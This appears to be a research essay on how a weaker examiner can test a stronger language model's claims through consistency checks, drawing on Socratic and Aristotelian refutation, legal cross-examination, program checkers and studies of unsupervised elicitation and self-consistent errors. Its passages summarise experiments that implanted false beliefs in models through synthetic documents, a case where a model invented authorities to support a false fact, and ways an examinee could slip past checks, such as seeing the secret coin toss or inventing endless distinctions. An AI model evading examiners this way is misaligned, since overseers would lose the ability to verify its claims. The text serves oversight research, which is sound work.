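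Richard Kraut replied that Socrates needs no such assumptions. Every argument starts from premises it does not prove, and a premise can be plausible enough to use without further support. Vlastos then conceded that the first assumption appears in only one of the dialogues, *Gorgias*. If this assumption held for language models, every false belief would clash with a true one, and enough questioning would find the clash. In Cohen and colleagues' transcripts, however, accepted false claims often came with false supporting answers, which is a reason to doubt that it holds.

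Benson (2009), in *Socratic Method*, takes the opposite view, that Socrates shows only that the premises and the original view cannot all be true. Socrates requires only that the other person believes each premise, and he requires the same of the original view, so he has no grounds for preferring the premises. He can still conclude that the person lacks the knowledge he claimed, if we also assume that someone who knows a subject has consistent beliefs about it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socratic elenchus or refutation* gives a similar reading, in which the contradiction shows that the speaker did not know what he was talking about. By Benson's count, Socrates examines 21 people with some claim to wisdom. None turns out to have it, and only seven come to accept that they don't.

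Knowledge does not require consistency, as Bolton argues from Aristotle's own examples in *The Aristotelian elenchus*. A master geometer can misread a diagram and accept a claim that conflicts with the principles of geometry, yet still know those principles. On this interpretation, which other Aristotle scholars dispute, a proper refutation shows that a particular belief is false by deriving its opposite from truths of the subject. That is why Aristotle says the premises must be things an expert is bound to know. If showing inconsistency were enough, the premises would not need to be true.

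So a contradiction can refute a particular claim only if the examiner has independent grounds for believing the other answers, as with the two high tides. Otherwise, the examiner should conclude only that the model has made a mistake somewhere. It can't conclude that the model doesn't understand the subject, because a model that understands a subject can still make mistakes.

### Whether a layperson can tell a doctor from a quack

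In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates argues that a layperson cannot tell experts from impostors. Another speaker, Critias, has proposed that temperance is a knowledge of what counts as knowledge. Socrates asks whether someone with only this general knowledge could recognise a real doctor. That person would have to question the doctor about health and disease, then judge whether the doctor's words were true and the treatment correct. Socrates concludes that only someone with medical knowledge, and so only another doctor, could judge this.

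The argument shows that a layperson can't certify a doctor, but a layperson can still catch a quack. Someone who can't confirm a diagnosis can notice that a "doctor" has prescribed a drug after agreeing that the patient is dangerously allergic to it. Aristotle's examination relies on mistakes like this one, so it will not catch an impostor who has learned to avoid them. Current language models mostly have learned to avoid them, and the seven that Potash tested passed almost all the elementary checks. With a strong model, the examiner will therefore find fewer contradictions that it can trace to something it knows, and a larger share of the contradictions it finds will depend on answers it cannot judge.

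### Evidence about the witness

Courts must decide how to treat a witness who contradicts himself when nobody can establish which of his statements is true. De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Legal Cross-Examination*, argue that cross-examination mainly aims to undermine the witness's reliability and usually does not settle the disputed fact.

They draw on the idea of higher-order evidence, which is evidence about the quality of one's evidence or reasoning. In a standard example, a pilot works out from her instruments that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying at an altitude where thin air impairs thinking and pilots get such calculations right only half the time. The altitude gives her a reason to doubt her answer, even though it is not evidence about the fuel.

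Cross-examination has the same effect on testimony. If a lawyer shows that the street was dark, this weakens a witness's report that the defendant was there, but it would equally weaken a report that he wasn't. In a Canadian trial over a killing in 1978, a witness testified that he had heard a remark that made the shooting sound planned. Under cross-examination he admitted that he had been very drunk, and it emerged that his first statement to the police did not mention the remark. These points remove much of the reason to believe that somebody made the remark, though they don't show that nobody did.

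When a model contradicts itself, the examiner should therefore usually return to what it would have thought without the model's testimony. Suppose a model says that a bridge design is safe and then contradicts itself about the loads. The examiner has lost a reason to think the bridge is safe but has not gained evidence that it will fall. The examiner should also trust the model's other statements about the bridge somewhat less, including the convenient ones. Its trust in the model's answers on unrelated subjects should fall less, because a model's abilities are so uneven.

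The comparison with courts has two limits. De Benedetto and Peruzzi discuss ordinary witnesses and leave expert witnesses to later work. A model that knows more than its examiner is closer to an expert, who offers reasoning as well as observations. Some of their examples also depend on evidence from outside the testimony. At O. J. Simpson's trial in 1995, the defence contradicted a detective's testimony with tapes of his own voice, and in a Colombian murder case, work records indicated that an alleged eyewitness had been somewhere else. An examiner that has only the model's answers must find the conflict within them, as the Canadian defence did with the two statements.

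Some philosophers deny that evidence about reliability can defeat the original evidence. Level-splitters hold that the two kinds of evidence bear on separate questions, and that the pilot's doubts about her reasoning should not change her belief about the fuel. Steadfasters hold that a belief justified by the original evidence stays justified. If the pilot's calculation was correct, the instruments still show that she has enough fuel, and she would be ignoring good evidence if she gave up her belief. Likewise, a valid proof stays valid however often the model contradicts itself when discussing it.

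De Benedetto and Peruzzi answer that anyone who takes this position must explain why an established practice like cross-examination seems designed to produce this kind of defeat. They accept that this will not convince the sceptics by itself, and it shouldn't, since an established practice can be mistaken. A weaker examiner has a better answer. The pilot can assess the instrument readings in front of her, but an examiner that cannot follow a proof has only the model's word that it is valid, so the model's reliability is most of the examiner's evidence. The objection does apply when the examiner can follow the argument. The examiner should then check the argument rather than reject it because of a contradiction in a side remark.

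### How true claims come to look false

Random variation is the simplest cause of a false alarm. A model can give different answers to the same question, so one that is right nine times out of ten will contradict itself the tenth time. Such variation explained less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase violations that Fluri and colleagues found.

Ambiguous wording can make two statements seem to contradict each other when they don't. Aristotle's definition of a refutation excludes such cases. A refutation must deny the same thing that the other person asserted, "not merely the name, but the reality", and in the same respect, relation, manner and time. In one of his examples, a thing is both double another and not double it, because it is twice as long but no wider. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand but still warn that some may describe different events.

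Technical language makes the problem worse, because the examiner may not know that a word has a special meaning. A model that calls the set of all real numbers "open" in one answer and "closed" in another has not contradicted itself, because in topology a set can be both. The examiner may also rely on a false rule. Bolton discusses an ancient attempt by Bryson to prove that one can construct a polygon with the same area as a circle. The attempt assumes that if there are things of some sort larger and smaller than a given thing, there is also one of that sort equal to it. This rule fails for polygons that geometers can construct by their permitted methods, though most people would find it obvious. A geometer who rightly denied that the construction was possible, but accepted the rule, would appear to lose the argument. False alarms of this kind should become more common as the capability gap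 grows.

The more side questions an examiner asks, the more likely the model is to get at least one wrong. If a model gets 3% of easy side questions wrong, independently of one another, the chance of at least one wrong answer in 20 questions is 46%. Some of these wrong answers will contradict the claim, as GPT-3's answer about Cristiano Ronaldo's club did. Aristotle saw the same weakness in people under questioning: "what we know, we often do not know in a different context."

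A model may also abandon a correct answer because the examiner pushes it. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, measured this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They showed the models 100 prompts, each with two candidate responses, and asked which response was better. They then repeated the question, asked neutrally for a second look, or challenged the verdict. A challenge could express doubt, mention experts who disagreed, or argue for one of the responses.

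Repetition and neutral requests changed almost no verdicts. When a challenge favoured the response the models had rejected, they reversed 49% of their verdicts. In a second test, the researchers chose which response to favour without regard to the models' verdicts, and 19.4% of the verdicts changed. Overall, these challenges moved verdicts towards the favoured response no more than a neutral request did, so the challenges seem to have unsettled the models more than they persuaded them. Appeals to authority had more effect than reasons. The models also reported high confidence in verdicts they later reversed.

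Both models are old, and they were comparing responses, not defending factual claims, so the percentages may be quite different for a current model under examination. Even so, a contradiction that appears only after the examiner has said that experts disagree is weaker evidence than one that appears between two neutral questions, because the examination itself may have produced it.

An examiner that wants to win will be tempted to press hard anyway. *Cross-Examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2021) uses a mathematical model to show how this can make verdicts worse. In its worked example, a patient sues a doctor and may be hiding a medical record that would defeat the claim. The defence can search for the record or rely on aggressive questioning, which makes every patient who is hiding a record look deceitful, but also 92% of those who have none. Once cross-examination is available, the defence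 stops searching. The court knows this and becomes more suspicious of patients who produce no record, so this crude questioning is enough to win. Wrong verdicts rise from 21% to 33% of cases.

These figures are based on invented numbers, and part of the increase comes from the abandoned search. But an AI examiner rewarded for finding contradictions has a similar incentive, and Cohen and colleagues came close to creating such an examiner when they told GPT-3 to imagine trying to prove the claim wrong. Fluet and Lanzi quote the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, who famously admired cross-examination but warned that a lawyer could use it to "make the truth appear like falsehood".

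### Following up a contradiction

Suppose a model says, in separate sessions, that treatment A cures a larger share of patients than treatment B in mild cases, that A also does so in severe cases, and that B cures a larger share overall. This will look impossible to many examiners.

When two answers conflict, the examiner should first repeat each question in fresh sessions. If the conflict appears only in some sessions, the examiner should provisionally accept the model's most frequent answer. If it persists, neither random variation nor a single slip explains it, although the model may be making the same mistake every time.

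Next, the examiner should check whether the answers conflict in meaning and not only in wording. It can use Aristotle's list to check that both answers are about the same thing, in the same respect and relation, and at the same time. Here the examiner would ask, again in separate sessions, what counts as a cure, which patients each comparison covers and over what period. It should also ask for definitions of technical terms, because words that are opposites in everyday speech may not be opposites in technical use.

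If the conflict remains, the examiner should show the model all the statements together and ask it to reconcile them. The request should be worded neutrally, without hinting at which statement the examiner suspects, and should allow the model to say that one of them is false. Similarly, in court, a witness's own lawyer can question the witness again after cross-examination. In Fluet and Lanzi's model, this second round of questioning gives the court more information but does not always improve the verdict.

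In this example the model might answer that doctors gave A mostly to severe cases, who seldom recover on any treatment, and supply these figures:

| Patients cured | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 9 of 10 | 80 of 100 |
| Severe cases | 30 of 100 | 2 of 10 |
| All cases | 39 of 110 | 82 of 110 |

The examiner can check by arithmetic that A does better in both groups (90% against 80%, and 30% against 20%) but worse overall (35% against 75%). The three statements can all be true, so they don't contradict each other.

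The figures may still be false. A model could have made them up to fit, so the reconciliation is a new claim that needs its own test. Dutta and Moharir found that when their models changed a verdict, the new justification often had little in common with the old one, which suggests that the models were justifying a decision they had already made. The examiner should therefore look for a consequence of the reconciliation that the model did not need in order to remove the conflict. It might ask in a fresh session, without mentioning the earlier answers, how doctors chose between the treatments. If the model says that they assigned patients at random, groups this lopsided would be very hard to explain.

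The last step, testing the explanation, is the hardest for a weaker examiner. Repeating a question takes no knowledge of the subject, and asking what words mean or requesting an explanation takes little. To test an explanation, the examiner has to work out what else would be true if it were correct. In the medical example, that took only arithmetic and common sense. But if two steps of a long proof seem to conflict, and the model replies that they use different definitions of "smooth", the examiner has to find out whether the definitions really differ and whether each step uses the right one. That requires a mathematician, just as Plato's test of a doctor required a doctor. A more capable model is also better at inventing a distinction that sounds right.

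The examination also has no natural end. Wolfsdorf reports Kraut's point about Socrates that someone who keeps withdrawing premises will eventually outlast a questioner with a finite supply of arguments. A model can likewise answer every new contradiction with a new distinction. The examiner should decide in advance how many of these explanations to accept, and should stop sooner if it cannot test one. The claim is then unproven, even if the explanation sounds convincing, and the examiner should pass the disputed point to someone who can check it.

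## When agreement among answers guarantees correctness, and when it does not

Suppose a model has learned a town's history from a chronicle in which every date is ten years late. According to the chronicle, a merchant founded the town in 1622, at the age of 30, and a bridge opened in 1650 and burned down in 1665. The true years are 1612, 1640 and 1655. When an examiner asks about these events, the model correctly answers that the bridge opened before the fire, that it was 15 years old when it burned, and that the founder was 58 when it opened.

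These questions concern the difference between two dates, and adding ten years to both leaves the difference unchanged. A thousand more questions about order, intervals and ages would not reveal the error. The examiner needs one date from another source, such as a letter from 1655 that describes the fire. If the examiner trusts the intervals, they can also use that letter to correct every other date.

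Before relying on a set of consistent answers, an examiner should ask whether a false account could satisfy the same rules. A false history of the town clearly could, but for some mathematical claims a false account almost never can. In those cases, a weak examiner can be practically certain of an answer that it couldn't have worked out itself.

### Questions that only a true claim lets the examinee answer

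*Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) introduces the idea with a blind tasting. Marla says she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. While her back is turned, Arthur pours Coke into one cup and Pepsi into another, choosing at random which cup gets which drink, and then asks her which is which. They do this 50 times. If she can't taste a difference, her chance of getting every round right is 1 in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a thousand trillion. Arthur can test her this way even if the drinks taste identical to him.

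In *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, Blum and Kannan (1995) brought this kind of reasoning to software. Their program checker tests a program's answer to one question by running that program on other questions. Arora and Barak work through the example of comparing graphs. A graph here is a set of numbered points with lines joining some of them, and two graphs are the same (isomorphic) if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. Trying every renumbering of 50 points would take about 3 × 10⁶⁴ attempts.

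Suppose the program says that graphs G₁ and G₂ are different. The checker then repeats four steps:

1. Toss a coin in secret to choose G₁ or G₂.
2. Renumber the points of the chosen graph at random, and call the result H.
3. Ask the program whether H is the same graph as G₁.
4. Reject the claim if the answer doesn't match the coin toss.

If the two graphs are different, H matches only the one it came from, and a correct program passes every round. If they are the same, a random renumbering of G₁ is exactly as likely to produce any given H as a random renumbering of G₂. H then gives no information about the coin toss, so the program's answer matches the toss with probability 1/2. The program therefore passes all k rounds with probability 1 in 2ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for 20 rounds.

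The checker only has to toss a coin, shuffle numbers and compare the program's reply with the result of the toss. The bound holds even for a program with unlimited computing power designed to deceive, so a wider capability gap doesn't weaken the test. The result of the toss must stay secret, because a program with access to it would pass every time.

When the program reports that the graphs are the same, the checker uses further questions to find the renumbering. It can mark one point of G₁, for example by attaching a distinctive tail, and then put the same mark on each point of G₂ in turn until the program reports that the marked graphs match. It repeats this for the other points of G₁, using a different mark for each. For 50 points this takes at most 1,275 questions. The checker then applies the renumbering and tests directly whether the lines coincide.

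A pass supports only this answer, not the program's other answers. A failure shows that the program is wrong somewhere, but possibly only about H. Under Blum and Kannan's definition, as Arora and Barak give it, the checker must accept a program that is right on every input and reject a wrong answer to the question at hand, each with probability of at least about two-thirds. Repeating the check can raise these probabilities. The checker may reject a correct answer if the program is wrong on other inputs, because the definition sets no requirement for that case.

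### A rule that many false answers obey

Now suppose that the examinee claims to know a function f that turns any string of n bits (zeros and ones) into a single bit. The examiner doesn't know the function, only that it is linear, which means that f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all strings x and y. Bits add without carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0 and 110 + 011 = 101. Moshkovitz (2016), in *Linearity Testing*, proves that every linear function has the form

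f(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

where each aᵢ is 0 or 1. In other words, the function picks out certain positions in the string and reports whether the number of ones there is odd.

The linearity test comes from *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, by Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994). The examiner chooses x and y at random, asks for f(x), f(y) and f(x + y), and checks whether f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y). *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, by Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues, studies how the failure rate relates to the distance of f from linearity. The failure rate is the share of random pairs that fail the check, and the distance is the share of strings on which f differs from the nearest linear function.

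For bit strings, the failure rate is never smaller than the distance. To see why, take each linear function g and let c(g) be the share of strings on which f and g agree, minus the share on which they disagree. The squares of these numbers add up to 1, and the chance that a random pair passes works out as

½ + ½ × (the sum of all the c(g)³)

If C is the largest of the c(g), the sum of the cubes is at most C times the sum of the squares. The squares sum to 1, so the chance of a pass is at most ½ + ½C, which is the share of strings on which f agrees with its nearest linear function.

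If 5% of pairs break the rule, the probability that 60 random pairs include at least one violation is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95.4%. An examiner who sees 60 passes therefore has good evidence that f agrees with some linear function on more than 95% of strings. The test takes 180 questions whether the strings have 10 bits or 100, although there are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits.

But it may be the wrong linear function. An examinee that answers 0 to everything passes every trial, because 0 + 0 = 0. All 2ⁿ linear functions pass every trial, and any two of them differ on exactly half of the strings, so an examinee with the wrong one always passes but is right on only half of the strings.

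As with the chronicle, the examiner needs information from outside the model. The value of f at the string with a single 1 in position i is aᵢ, so verifying these n values determines the whole function. For strings of three bits, suppose the examiner has verified that f(100) = 1, f(010) = 0 and f(001) = 1. Then f(110) must be 1, f(111) must be 0, and the other values follow similarly. For strings of 100 bits, 100 such values determine all of the roughly 10³⁰ answers. Detecting that a linear function is wrong takes fewer verified values, because each one at a random string has a 1/2 chance of revealing the error. Ten such checks will reveal it 99.9% of the time.

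An examinee that computes f correctly on 95% of strings may still be wrong on the string x that the examiner cares about. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains that a program that passes the test can then be corrected. The examiner picks a random string r, asks for f(x + r) and f(r), and adds the answers, which should give f(x). Each question on its own is a random string, so each answer is wrong at most 5% of the time and the sum at most 10%. The majority of five such sums, each with a new r, is wrong less than 1% of the time. The examinee can't give a special false answer about x, because neither question on its own reveals x.

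### What factual and scientific claims lack

The questions in these tests look alike to the examinee, which can't tell which graph a renumbered graph came from or which check a random string belongs to. But a question about when the bridge burned down is obviously about the bridge. A model with a false story about the bridge can recognise every question related to the story and answer to fit it.

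In mathematics, the answers also constrain one another. If f is far from every linear function, f(x) + f(y) differs from f(x + y) for so many pairs of x and y that random sampling finds such pairs. But a false statement about a drug's side effects doesn't have to contradict anything else the model says about medicine, so random questions about medicine may never reveal it.

Science often supplies some structure that the answers must fit, but that structure tends to leave a number undetermined. In the example of the sagging beam, suppose the model gives the right formula, FL³/3EI, but a value for the stiffness E that is twice the true value. Every deflection it calculates will be half what it should be. The answers will still have the right units, agree in every limiting case and stand in the right proportions to one another, so someone has to measure a piece of the steel to find the error.

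The linearity test needs fixed answers as well. An examinee that remembers its replies to x and y can add them when the examiner asks about x + y. To prevent this, Arora and Barak describe putting the question to a second examinee that can't communicate with the first, and accepting the answer only if the two agree. They compare this to police questioning two suspects in separate rooms. Using separate sessions of a language model has much the same effect. The graph test doesn't need fixed answers, because remembering earlier rounds doesn't help the examinee guess the next coin toss.

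Some claims outside mathematics can be tested blind. To test a model's claim that it can tell apart the poems of two little-known authors, an examiner with signed copies can remove the names, shuffle the poems and ask who wrote each one. Twenty correct answers out of 20 would show that the model can tell the poems apart, but not how. One author may simply write longer poems. Many claims can't be tested this way because the examiner has no answer key, and outside mathematics there is rarely a proof that a computer could check instead.

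### The search for truth inside the model

Researchers have met the same difficulty when using consistency to look for truth in a model's internal workings. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) presents a method meant to find what a model knows, even when its written answers are wrong. The method uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and is not given the right answers.

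Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe, which is a simple formula applied to the activations, gives each text a probability of being true. Call these p⁺ and p⁻. Training adjusts the probe to make the following quantity as small as possible across all the questions:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

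The first square is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from assigning 50% to everything. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were on average 4% more accurate than the models' direct answers, and they stayed accurate when a prompt led the model to write false answers.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of a question can satisfy this condition, even one unrelated to truth. For example, suppose a probe sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the question contains an even number of letters, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both squares are then zero for every question, so the probe gets a perfect score without representing anything about cats. A probe that gets every answer wrong also scores perfectly. Burns and colleagues therefore needed known answers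 to choose between a probe and its opposite, by checking which was right more than half the time.

The proof shows only that such probes can exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments to see whether training would find them. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. Many CCS probes learned to detect the added word and did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. When the prompt instead contained the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only have been detecting whether two words in the prompt matched.

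They also doubted that stricter consistency conditions would solve the problem. A model trained on the internet is likely to represent the beliefs of many groups and characters, and a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. The models in both studies are long out of date, but the proof still holds because it doesn't depend on which model is used.

### Coherence with a trained model as the guide

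Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a much more demanding condition. Their method, internal coherence maximization, labels a set of statements true or false without outside help, then trains the model on those labels. It looks for labels that don't contradict one another and that are also mutually predictable, meaning that the model can guess each label after seeing all the others. The score for a set of labels is

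α × (the sum of the log-probabilities of each label given all the others) − (the number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts from about eight random labels. It adds or revises one at a time, repairs any contradiction this creates, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, so as not to get stuck.

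The table gives percentage accuracy for Llama 3 models. The last column shows accuracy after training on recorded correct answers, except for the comparison of replies, which used labels from human annotators.

| Task in Wen and colleagues | CCS | Coherence maximization | Training on outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
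| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| Guessing which of two bloggers is male | not given | 79.7 | 80.5 |

The last task matters most for a weak examiner, because people scored only about 60% on it. Here coherence brought out an ability in the model greater than that of the people who might have supervised it.

Wen and colleagues also built a task on which the method was bound to fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and did not tell the model. The method did no better than chance. Preferring poems that mention the sun is perfectly consistent, but nothing in the model's training made that the natural meaning of "better".

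In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability, which is the probability of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on. The information comes from the model's training text, where it learned these probabilities. The researchers prove that choosing coherent answers works well when the model's probabilities are close to the process that generates the true answers.

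This kind of coherence requires more than an absence of contradiction, so it can distinguish between accounts that logic alone can't. The shifted chronicle is as consistent as the true history, but a model that has read many other accounts of the period may find the true dates more predictable. In that case, the training text has supplied the known date. If most of that text was copied from the chronicle, the same method will favour the false dates.

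Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), give reasons to discount some of the results. When they ran the published code on the task of comparing replies, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. They also found that much simpler methods do nearly as well. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between its unaided accuracy and its accuracy with many correctly labelled examples. Feeding its own predictions back as examples, while removing contradictions, closed 83–100% of it.

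Another problem with the TruthfulQA result is that the consistency rule used some of the ground truth, which may account for part of the 90.9%. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and the candidate answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The rule required all four to have the same label because the recorded answers mark all four as false. A model that has learned only that London is a capital can therefore label Saint Petersburg false too.

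The two groups disagree about how much the logical rule contributes. Wen and colleagues credit mutual predictability with most of their success, and found that removing the rule mainly made the search more likely to end up giving every statement the same label. Shrivastava and colleagues count the rule among the two most useful ingredients. The rule does add information on the maths problems, because two different numerical answers can't both be right. If the model is confident that one is right, the rule implies that the others are wrong.

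In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of such methods, though not Wen and colleagues' full procedure, under less favourable conditions. They took pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a character who agreed with one solution at random. Most methods' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points. They also asked for labels of whether political statements were factually correct, and nearly all the methods produced labels that followed the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts.

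The methods also gave political opinions, which have no agreed right answer, scores almost as extreme as those they gave solutions to maths problems. An examiner couldn't use those scores to tell which questions the model could answer. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed in practice, because people use these methods when they have no correct answers to compare with.

One of their results shows that a little outside knowledge can help considerably. They trained methods on computer commands, 99% or 100% of which were safe, then tested how well the methods ranked safe commands above malicious ones. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No method that relied on the commands alone scored above 0.75. A probe trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 but 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter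 version, so the benefit isn't dependable.

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a more direct way to add verified values. A model predicts how a particular group, such as people in Nigeria, would answer a survey, using Wen and colleagues' method to make the predictions cohere. The procedure then takes the four predictions with the lowest confidence, gets the real answers from people, holds those answers fixed and runs the search again. Accuracy on other questions rose substantially for the three groups with the worst predictions, including by 33% for Nigeria, and did not change significantly for the rest. In those three groups, the measured coherence of the answers fell as accuracy rose.

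## Errors that survive because the answers fit together

A medical test question describes a pregnant woman whose doctors are testing her for Lyme disease. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave the question to two versions of Llama 3 8B, a small and now outdated model, and shuffled the answer options each time. The basic version picked different drugs depending on the order. The version trained to follow instructions always picked tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. An examiner who repeated the question would have caught only the basic version.

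A self-consistent error is a false answer that a model repeats when asked again. These errors are hardest to catch when the model's supporting answers fit the false one, just as the dates in the chronicle fit together even though they were ten years late.

### How a false answer comes to be repeated and supported

The simplest cause of consistent errors is a mistake that appears often in the training text. Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 models on TruthfulQA, whose questions target popular misconceptions, and on Med-HALT, the medical test that includes the Lyme disease question. Accuracy was similarly low on both. But when the researchers varied the prompt, most errors on TruthfulQA stayed the same, while answers on Med-HALT often changed, as if the models were guessing. The method may explain part of this difference, because the researchers shuffled the answer options on Med-HALT but only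 the order of the worked examples on TruthfulQA.

A false belief does more harm when the model uses it as a premise. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such beliefs by training Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that treated a falsehood as true. One falsehood was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They then set tasks that depended on the temperature without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a bakery kitchen or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained this way usually gave answers consistent with the falsehood, unless it was blatant. An examiner who asked about the oven, the kitchen and the budget could have received three answers that all supported the wrong temperature.

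In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained models to accept any fact placed in a marked part of the prompt. One model used a false fact in a programming task and in answering a request for advice. It invented authorities to support the fact and dismissed the true account as outdated.

Agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps, can also fail because of an early mistake, such as a badly chosen search. Mehta (2026) argues in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* that such a mistake commits the agent to a path that leads to a wrong answer. This would explain why a single run fails. For ten runs to end in the same wrong answer, the agent must also go wrong in a similar way each time, and Mehta's study can't show why it does because it only observed the runs.

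Finally, a false answer that stays in the model's context can lead to more false answers. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, calls this snowballing. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30 and added misleading context. Accuracy fell to 33.8%. The misleading text didn't come from the model's own earlier answers, so this is only indirect evidence of snowballing. Asking each question in a separate session keeps earlier false answers out of the context, but it doesn't prevent errors that come from misconceptions, false premises or early wrong steps.

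### Fifteen samples that agree

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) generated a model's main answer to a question with no randomness, then sampled 15 more answers with some randomness. They classified a wrong main answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing as the main answer, and as an inconsistent error if even one differed. Two answers had the same meaning if each implied the other. This definition covers only repetition, and the study did not look at supporting answers.

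They counted both kinds of error in nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, using questions from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models got larger, but self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer mistakes, but repeating a question could expose a smaller share of them. If this trend continues in today's much stronger models, repetition will expose a smaller and smaller share of errors as the capability gap grows.

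Tan and colleagues then tested several error detectors, which score each answer for how likely it is to be wrong. The researchers measured performance by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

One of the detectors, semantic entropy, samples several answers and groups them by meaning. In its simplest form, if p is the share of answers in a group, the score is

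−(the sum over all groups of p × log p)

Ten answers that all mean the same thing score 0, and an even split between two meanings scores 0.69. The table gives Tan and colleagues' AUROC figures for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average probability of the words in the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
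| Probe on the model's activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy did worse largely because the researchers selected errors whose samples did not vary, which left almost no variation for it to detect. Some right answers did vary, and these looked more suspicious than the errors, which is how the figure can fall below 0.5. The other rows are more informative because those detectors also did worse, even though they don't measure variation between samples. Even a probe trained on the model's internal activations had more trouble telling these errors from right answers.

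Ganesh and colleagues found something similar with four detectors of their own choosing. On TruthfulQA, none gave significantly different average scores to right and wrong answers, but all four gave different scores to stable and unstable ones. They conclude that such methods detect consistency rather than correctness. That conclusion is too strong for their other two main benchmarks, where three of the four detectors separated right answers from wrong ones. It fits best where errors come from widespread misconceptions, since these errors tend to be stable.

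The method in the last row of the table relies on different models often making different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore ran each answer through a second model, trained a probe on that model's activations, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. The second model did not have to be stronger. For answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, adding a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.825 to 0.845, and adding one with 70 billion raised it to 0.879. However, training the probes required answers already marked as right or wrong.

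The 9.6% figure may not apply to other pairs of models. Llama 3.1 70B is five times the size of the model it was compared with, so some of the difference probably arises because it knows more of the answers. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites an audit by Ding that found confident errors recurring across models from different providers.

### Agents that fail the same way each time

Mehta tested newer models on tasks that took several steps. Four agents each attempted 200 questions from HotpotQA ten times, for 8,000 runs in all. The questions require combining facts from several passages, and the agents could search for documents, retrieve one or give a final answer.

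Mehta called an agent consistent on a question if its ten runs contained at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they contained four or more. This standard is looser than requiring 15 matching answers, and it applies to the agent's actions, so two runs could give the same answer and still count as different. The table gives accuracy in per cent, the AUROC for detecting wrong majority answers, and the percentage of those wrong answers on which the agent was consistent. Mehta reports this percentage for Claude and Llama, and the percentages for the other two agents can be calculated from the published counts.

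| Agent in Mehta | Accuracy | Accuracy when consistent | Accuracy when inconsistent | AUROC | Errors that were consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5 | 86.4 | 60.3 | 0.62 | 61 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6 | 85.9 | 53.1 | 0.69 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7 | 82.3 | 64.7 | 0.71 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 86.5 | 41.2 | 0.78 | 32 |

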